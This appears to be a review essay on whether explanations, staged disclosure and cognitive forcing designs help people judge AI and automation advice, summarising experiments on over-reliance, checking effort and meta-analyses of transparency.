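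People whose stated belief doesn't change may still have learned something. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, or not bother to move a slider for a small change. But rounding alone seems unlikely to explain the people who never changed their answer. With an S of 10, they should have shifted by about 15 points over a task, too much for rounding to the nearest ten to hide. Very firm starting beliefs or boredom could still explain their unchanged answers.

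People were more likely to revise their belief when the result was further from what they had expected, and somewhat more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one. Neither their knowledge of AI nor their general tendency to trust automation predicted whose beliefs would stay the same over a task, so a designer could not easily identify these users in advance.

Participants decided whether to use the AI's answers mainly by how accurate they believed it was, so someone whose belief never changes is likely to keep accepting or rejecting too much advice, even with feedback after every answer. Biswas and colleagues suggest that showing a running total of the AI's right and wrong answers might work better than showing one result at a time, but they have not yet tested this.

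## Explanations on request and after the user's own judgement

People start with different expectations of a system and revise them at different rates, so no fixed level of explanation is likely to suit everyone. An interface could instead let users ask for detail, or withhold advice until they have thought about the problem themselves. In experiments so far, letting people ask for detail has not made their decisions more accurate. Making them think first has sometimes reduced over-reliance, but usually without raising overall accuracy.

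### What people expected of a transparent mood meter

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people try two versions of their mood meter for written text, with and without coloured words showing how it reached its reading.

Before using either version, participants watched animations of both processing Latin filler text and predicted how accurate each would be for them. They expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24 for the plain one (p = 0.022). One participant explained, "I can see how it works." They then used each version while writing about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, their ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between the versions, and exactly half said they would choose the plain one in future.

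The lead was only a third of a point to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence that it disappeared. It might well have, though, because people writing about their own lives noticed wrongly coloured words at once, whereas nobody can spot them in Latin. One participant remained bothered that the meter had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others preferred the plain version because they overestimated it. Both versions used the same model, which added up weights for individual words and was off by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but about a quarter of the people who chose the plain version said that it took the whole context into account.

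Springer and Whittaker also watched 12 students use the meter while thinking aloud. Half saw the coloured words as they typed, and half could reveal them afterwards with a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student had assumed the reading was a simple ratio of positive to negative words. The colours contradicted this, and the student's reaction became the paper's title, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*. The model gives some words much more weight than others, so a single "angry" can cancel out several mildly positive words. A negative reading for a mostly green text puzzled another student, who then worked out that "upset" counted for more than the rest.

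An explanation is useful when it shows users that their theory of how the system works is wrong, even if they then think less of the system. But an explanation can also make a correct system look wrong. One model treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which several students thought was a mistake, but people in a low mood do use "I" more often.

### Explanations in stages

One student pressed the button, saw the coloured words and tried to press it again, wanting "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker took this as a model for progressive disclosure, an old principle of interface design that keeps advanced features hidden until the user asks for them. They suggest stages like these for the mood meter:

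| Request | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| None | The overall reading |
| First | A sentence saying that the reading comes from the positive and negative weights of the words |
| Second | The few words that contributed most |
| Third | More of the contributing words |
| Later | How the researchers collected the data, or a summary of the model |

They did not test this sequence. The button in their study had one stage, and only a few students used it.

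Explaining a system in stages would spare people explanations they don't want, but Springer and Whittaker also suggest that users may benefit from simple early feedback that hides possible errors. Hiding errors is fairly harmless in a mood meter, whose users already know how they feel, but people who are getting advice need to see the errors most of all. Someone who wrongly believes that a system considers the whole context has little reason to ask how it works. Springer and Whittaker propose the same approach for predicting a patient's risk of disease, starting with a score and a short explanation and ending with a tool for changing the patient's details. A doctor who found a wrong score plausible might never go past the first stage, and explaining only surprising answers carries a similar risk.

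The system, rather than the user, could decide when to explain. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 people received recommendations from a language model on a very small device. Trust and satisfaction were lower when explanations appeared depending on the model's confidence than when they were always on the screen. This result doesn't show which design led to better choices.

### Operators who chose their own level

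The two 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people make better use of detail they have asked for. In one block of 50 missions with unmanned vehicles, participants could choose between the low- and high-transparency displays. The researchers expected that people who chose the detailed display would read it more thoroughly and so catch more of the adviser's mistakes.

| | First experiment (73 people) | Second experiment (88 people) |
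|---|---|---|
| When people chose | Before seeing the advice | At any time during the mission |
| Missions with high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| People who always chose it | 5% | 14% |

Having the choice did not improve sensitivity or correct rejections compared with either fixed level. In the first experiment, people accepted 91 per cent of the right advice when they could choose, compared with 88 and 92 per cent at the fixed levels. If they had opened the detailed display on a random 39 per cent of missions, we would expect them to have accepted between 89 and 90 per cent. They may have been able to pick some of the missions where it helped, but a difference of about one point is too small to tell. They were also more inclined to accept advice than at fixed low transparency.

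Tatasciore and colleagues think people turned down the detail to save effort. It appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen, but it was still more to read. People may have misjudged this effort, because in the second experiment they made correct decisions faster when the detailed display was always there. Choosing can also add work, as participants in the first experiment rated their workload higher after the block with a choice than after the fixed block, even though the fixed block was twice as long.

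People may also have been poor judges of when they needed the detail. They mostly chose it for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others). But the advice is not necessarily wrong on a hard mission. Checking is most valuable when the advice is wrong and the mission looks easy, which is when these participants were least likely to check. In the first experiment, they chose before seeing the advice, so they could not have reacted to it if it looked suspicious. They hardly took the stakes into account, choosing high transparency on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones (p = 0.10).

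The researchers suggest showing users how difficult each mission is likely to be, perhaps based on their own past performance. This would help people who underestimate the task, but it would not help them identify which advice to doubt.

The experiments also gave choice little opportunity to help, because the detailed display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall in either experiment. The researchers cannot fairly compare the missions on which people chose the display with the rest, because the chosen missions were harder. They could separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the display by pairing participants, so that one chooses when to see the detailed display and the other gets it on the same missions without asking.

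In an earlier vehicle experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people asked for the detail on 68 per cent of trials. They reported more trust than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. They also decided faster, which is unsurprising because they could skip steps. The comparison cannot show whether asking for detail is better than having it on the screen from the start. It also gives no reason to think that participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' own study would have done better by asking more often, and the researchers hesitate to say that those participants asked too rarely.

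### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. Clinicians have used them for years, for example in checklists and in pauses before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers.

For each picture of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who compared the list with the picture could notice what was missing.

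Two designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs withheld both at first. Participants had to press a button to see them in one design, wait 30 seconds in another, and in the third make their own decision before seeing them, which they could then revise. Each participant used two designs, one of which could be a design with no AI.

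| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent (p = 0.003). For the complete answer, which included the replacement, the fall from 30 to 26 per cent was not significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse than people who had no AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

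Total accuracy barely changed, although people caught many more errors. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people accepted about 72 per cent of its correct advice when they saw it immediately and about 67 per cent with forcing. These figures correspond to a rise in sensitivity from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more cautious and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but these estimates are rough because they come from rounded group averages.

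The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a simple button may work about as well as requiring people to decide first. In this experiment, the button hid the advice itself until people pressed it. In Tatasciore's experiments, the recommendation appeared whether or not people asked for detail, so they could accept it without thinking about the mission.

### The cost in ratings, and who benefited

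Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed advice immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. Their main evidence is that participants who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less. This is not necessarily a drawback of forcing, since noticing a system's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less.

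The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing mainly helped high scorers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on complete answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent for high scorers and from 3 to 6 per cent for low scorers, and only the first increase was significant. But both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient to remove, high scorers by 21 points and low scorers by 17. The difference between those gains is well within chance, so the evidence that forcing widens inequality is weak.

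High scorers liked the forcing designs less. They rated their trust in these designs at 3.56, compared with 3.89 for immediate advice, while low scorers gave 3.93 to both. A company that chose its interface by asking its most engaged users might therefore drop the design that helped them.

Forcing has also failed in a professional setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* mentions work in which forcing increased uncritical acceptance, and warns of alert fatigue, in which doctors stop responding to warnings because they see so many.

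A milder form of cognitive forcing leaves part of the explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts, and found that the explanations reduced over-reliance. However, *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation but less well than the complete solution. Withholding information may make people think, but it also leaves them less to check.

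### Forcing with language models

A language model's answer can be a whole document, which gives users far more to check than a single meal suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

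After a first assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then assessed the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered what would happen if a step changed (the what-if exercise; p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend the assumptions exercise. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise, so the comparison doesn't show that either exercise reduced over-reliance. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, although it had the worse results.

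The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no exercise. This and several other effects are in the opposite direction to the raw figures, which suggests the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor support for either exercise.

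Doctors can also make their own diagnosis before they see the model's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The system then wrote a synthesis of both opinions that pointed out where they disagreed. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI's opinion came first, 82 per cent when it came second, and 75 per cent when clinicians used traditional resources. The trial therefore supports the collaboration overall but gives no sign that deciding first is better.

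One reason may be that the model's second opinion was not independent. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the clinician answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI answered first. The model had instructions to reason independently, but it could evidently draw on the clinician's answer. Buçinca's simulated AI gave the same advice whatever the participant had decided. To get the same protection from a language model, designers would have to keep the user's answer out of its input.

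Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. This protects them if the summary is misleading, but it also means they may not benefit from a summary that includes something they missed.

Making a model's advice optional does not protect people from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could ask GPT-4o for help with six fictitious cases. About 70 per cent did so, and the group whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

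Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help, which would limit the annoyance. An interface would then need a way to recognise doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested a gentler version with 72 physicians and advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its six cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning.

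The physicians did not have to decide first or wait, so the trial shows the value of directing attention rather than forcing thought. Because it tested both cues together, it cannot show which one helped. Other models may recognise errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than the mistakes a model makes by itself. If all the models shared a mistake, the light would be green, and the physician would have one more reason to accept the mistake.

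## Why more detail does not reliably help people catch errors

Designs that make people stop and think are based on the assumption that people could catch more mistakes if they tried. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that checking advice is often not worth the effort. In their account, people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, and accept the advice unchecked when the effort is greater. People may also miss mistakes because they treat any explanation as a sign of competence, or because long explanations make the important details hard to find.

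### When checking is worth the effort

In a simple version of this account, a user checks the advice when

p × s × V > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, V is what the user gains from a right answer instead of a wrong one, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as V.

Suppose a user earns $1 for each right answer, and working out an answer alone takes effort that the user values at 50 cents. One explanation lets the user fully check the AI's answer with 10 cents of effort. Another highlights a few words, which takes 3 cents of effort to read but reveals only one mistake in ten.

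| Way of checking | Effort | Expected gain if 20% of advice is wrong | Expected gain if 5% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working it out alone | 50 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Explanation that allows a full check | 10 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Highlighted words | 3 cents | 2 cents | 0.5 cents |

If a fifth of the advice is wrong, only the full check is worth making, because the highlighted words are easy to read but reveal too little. If the adviser improves and only 5 per cent of its advice is wrong, even the full check takes more effort than it is worth, and the user stops catching mistakes although the explanation is as good as before. An explanation would also make little difference on an easy task that took 10 cents' worth of effort to do alone, because the user would already be checking.

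V is the gain to the user. A clerk who approves a wrong refusal may lose nothing, while the applicant loses a loan, so the clerk may check far less than the applicant would want.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having participants look for the exits of mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted a path to explain its answer.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
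|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | Effort needed to follow the explanation | Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow |
| 4 | 114 | Payment for a right answer | Over-reliance fell as the payment rose |
| 5 | 76 | Value in money that people put on an explanation | Higher for easier explanations and for harder mazes |

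(These numbers add up to more than the paper's total of 731, perhaps because some studies shared participants.)

The results fit the inequality well and may also explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a list of ingredients is little help to someone guessing the contents of a meal from a photo, because they have to check the list against the same photo.

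### Explanations that make an answer checkable

A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this ease of checking is what matters. They compare such tasks to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may be very hard to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. They acknowledge that the comparison has a limit, because showing that one path is wrong does not show that the maze has no other way out.

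Most explanations do not let people verify the AI's answer. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the defendant's age and record as the main reasons, the list describes how the model reached its prediction, but a judge cannot use it to check whether the prediction is right. People feel reassured when the reasons match what they already believe. Fok and Weld suggest that when the reasons don't match, people often explain the difference away.

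Fok and Weld therefore argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters little for judging a single answer. The visible price formula, for example, was completely faithful but still made people worse at correcting one of the model's big mistakes.

Researchers sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone, called complementary performance.

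| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No verification, no complementary performance | 21 |
| No verification, complementary performance that may not be due to the explanation | 3 |
| Verification and complementary performance | 5 |

The perfect match is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and the classification was not always obvious. For example, two studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts with written explanations, but only the one with interactive explanations was counted as allowing verification. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people catch some of an excellent model's mistakes and still leave them less accurate than the model.

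People may also miss errors that they have enough information to find. In the pooled vehicle experiments, the detailed display contained what people needed to find the mistakes, but they did not reject more wrong advice when they had it. Comparing the display with the map took effort and most of the advice was right, so the inequality predicts that many people would not check.

### Persuasion and overload

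People who don't check an explanation may still react to its presence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this with people and an AI that were about equally accurate, so that blindly agreeing with the AI would not raise anyone's score. The tasks included judging whether a text was positive or negative, with the influential words highlighted, and answering logic questions, with written reasons. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, even when humans had written the explanations. On questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have alone.

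People and AI together beat either one alone in this study, but Fok and Weld note that this also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These are two of the three uncertain tasks in their table.

Placebo explanations are a more direct test, because they contain no useful information to check. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted them about as much as genuine explanations. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer text raised confidence in the same answer.

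The maze experiments show that the mere presence of an explanation is not always enough to persuade people. Over-reliance on the easy mazes was the same with and without one. People also became more careful when a right answer paid more. The two accounts are compatible if people fall back on impressions when checking is too hard or not worth the effort. Explanations should then persuade most when readers find them hardest to check, as with the written reasons in Bansal's study or a fluent answer from a language model.

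There is less evidence for overload as a general explanation. If extra detail usually overwhelmed people, they should report more mental effort when they see more of it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on automation. Only two found that transparency increased workload, and the others that reported on workload found no change or a decrease.

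Where the detail appears may matter more than how much there is. In the third of Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear simulator experiments, separate displays showed the automation's activities. The crews did not report a higher workload, but they detected fewer irregularities in the plant and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the new displays drew attention away from the plant. Cutting the text would give crews less to read, but it would not solve that problem.

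### Pooled results for automation and explainable AI

The most favourable overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), which statistically combined the results of many studies. Short (2026) reports their effect sizes in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

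| Effect of adding transparency | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Reliance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors both in routine work and when the automation failed, but the reduction was less than half as large during failures, which is when catching errors matters. It also increased reliance about four times as much during failures as in routine work. This combination is worrying, though it is unclear from the summary how much of the extra reliance was on bad advice.

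These figures are second-hand and hard to reconcile with another summary. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) calls the effect on accuracy large in its introduction and small to medium in its discussion, although Wickens co-wrote the meta-analysis.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also tend to favour transparency. Transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones in most of the experiments that measured their decisions about automated proposals. Results were less clear when people only monitored the automation. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because many of the experiments reported too few statistics. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the field, and sample sizes ranged from ten to 176.

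Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten automation studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. With only ten studies and varied results, it could easily have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't refute the large average benefit that Sargent and colleagues found. But it does suggest that their result depends on which studies they included.

The pooled results for explainable AI are less encouraging. In a meta-analysis that Short cites as evidence that explanations improve performance, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people with explained AI advice did better than people working alone. They found no effect when they compared explained advice with unexplained advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.23), and that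 explanations made no clear difference. Atf and Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

Part of the disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. Sargent and colleagues test whether people do better with more transparency than with less, while Vaccaro and colleagues test whether people working with an AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. If transparency raised a team's accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, but the AI alone was right 90 per cent of the time, transparency would have helped by the first standard, but the team would still fail the second.

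The tasks also differ. Operators of vehicles or power plants can usually compare the automation's reasoning with facts on their screens, while participants in explainable AI studies often have to predict whether a stranger will reoffend or repay a loan, which nobody can verify at the time.

### Errors inside and outside the display

Short tested how much it matters whether the display reveals the system's mistake. Students decided whether a school should close for snow. The correct decision was to close if six inches or more fell. They saw a forecast that was right about this decision either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. For half of their 20 decisions, they also saw the raw data behind it: temperature, humidity, air pressure and whether the wind would carry the storm to the school.

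In the first experiment, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if a forecaster had read the instruments correctly but the weather had turned out differently. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, as if the forecaster had miscalculated, so a careful reader could in principle catch the error.

| Effect of showing the data | First experiment: data matched the forecast | Second experiment: data matched the outcome |
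|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 202 | 161 |
| Following the forecast | No significant change | Fell |
| Accuracy of decisions | Fell | No significant change |
| Trust at the end | No significant change | Rose |
| Thought forecasts with data were more accurate | 55% | 63% |

Nobody could have used the data to catch the errors in the first experiment, so accepting wrong advice was not necessarily poor judgement. To distinguish bad outcomes from poor judgement, Fok and Weld recommend assessing reliance by the person's strategy as well as by the outcome.

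In the second, more informative experiment, people noticed that something was wrong often enough to follow the forecast less, but they did not become more accurate, so they must have rejected good forecasts along with bad ones. Short thinks the data were too ambiguous. Two signs of heavy snow meant four to six inches and three meant six to eight. Participants did not know this rule, and the decision changed at the boundary between the two ranges. The errors were visible in the display but still hard to check.

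The experiments used different forecasts with and without data, which weakens the accuracy results in particular. At 70 per cent reliability, two of the ten forecasts with data predicted exactly six inches, compared with one of the ten without. People did worst on predictions close to six inches, so the fall in accuracy in the first experiment may not be entirely due to the data.

In both experiments, about 80 per cent of participants still made only positive comments about the data, and more than half believed that it came with better forecasts, although the forecasts were equally reliable. This is consistent with people taking detail as a sign of quality.

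Training might make checking easier, but telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports a vehicle experiment in which some participants received a message when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. High transparency improved accuracy, but the message neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of transparency.

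Explaining the system once, before use, may be more promising. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an automated aid. They learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. Turning left went against the usual rule, but they followed 61 per cent of the aid's correct advice to do so, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice (68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent).

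An explanation like this takes effort only once and can help with many decisions. But the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm since the earlier study, and they had no control group. The paper also reports in one place that safer steering of the ships was confirmed, and in another that it was not.

### More and less reliable advice

According to the inequality, explanations should matter more when the advice is often wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) varied both transparency and reliability in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. Their 54 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Each made 20 decisions at each level of reliability.

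At low transparency, participants saw only the AI's prediction. The medium level added charts for the two most important features, such as the share of people with each level of education who earned more than $50,000. The high level also added a confidence score.

When the advice was 60 per cent reliable, people at the medium and high transparency levels accepted more of the right advice than people at the low level (p = 0.007 and 0.020). At 75 and 90 per cent, transparency made no significant difference to how much right advice they accepted. It did not significantly change how much wrong advice people accepted at any level of reliability. People at the high transparency level took longer to reject wrong predictions, but they did not reject more of them.

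The researchers conclude that transparency can increase appropriate reliance on a weak system without increasing over-reliance. The evidence for the increase in appropriate reliance is stronger than the evidence that over-reliance did not rise. With about 18 people per transparency level, each level had roughly 144 judgements on wrong advice at 60 per cent reliability and only 36 at 90 per cent, so the study could have missed a considerable change in over-reliance. The charts also contained facts about the population that would help anyone guess an income, with or without an AI, so they may have helped more by giving evidence about the answer than by explaining the model.

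Other experiments show no consistent pattern. In Short's second experiment, the data increased final trust mainly when the forecasts were 70 per cent reliable. Short also describes two earlier studies in which transparency had about the same effect at high and low reliability, and a third in which it made people's trust depend more on reliability.

A system could instead show people which of its answers are less reliable. In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, half of 56 students saw a confidence figure with each of the ship aid's recommendations.

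| Difficulty of the turn | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much trust they had. People followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice with the figures and 51 per cent without them, but in such a small study this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

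The figures understated how much the aid's reliability varied, rising only from 67 to 77 per cent between advice that was wrong two times in five and advice that was never wrong. As with Tatasciore and colleagues' confidence labels, even the least certain advice was usually right. People also followed less advice on the harder turns overall, which suggests that they could partly judge the difficulty from the screen or from earlier mistakes, and so had less to gain from a confidence score.

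### The case against using explanations to calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of 49 researchers, conclude from results like these that it is false to assume explanations can be relied on to calibrate trust. Their criticism applies to post-hoc explanations of complex models, but not to models that people can read directly or to developers using the same tools to find faults.

Part of their case is that people take explanations as a sign of competence and so defer to a system even when it is wrong. As evidence, they cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points compared with working without AI. This serious drop shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the bias, but it does not show that the explanations made the bias more harmful.

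There is also a logical problem with the many post-hoc methods that explain a complex model by building a second, simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, people would already understand the original and wouldn't need a separate explanation. If it doesn't match, users need a third model to explain the mismatch, and so on without end. This is a good argument against expecting a simplified model to explain the original completely. An incomplete explanation may still be useful, but whether it helps people catch mistakes has to be tested experimentally.

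The best evidence against this argument comes from the maze studies, where explanations reduced over-reliance without any forcing. Participants did not need to know how the AI had found the path, so the gap between the explanation and the model's inner workings did not matter. But these results only support explanations that provide evidence for an answer, which do not necessarily describe how the system decided. The studies also measured reliance, by whether people accepted wrong answers, and reliance can improve without trust becoming better calibrated. In Short's second experiment, people trusted the forecasts more but followed them less.

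Afroogh and colleagues also want verification, but mainly by experts who test and certify a system before others rely on it. They compare such a system to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification could give users a much better idea of how often a system is right, and it would spare them work they may be unable to do. But users could not tell from certification which answers are wrong, and an explanation they can check may be the only help available for that at the time.
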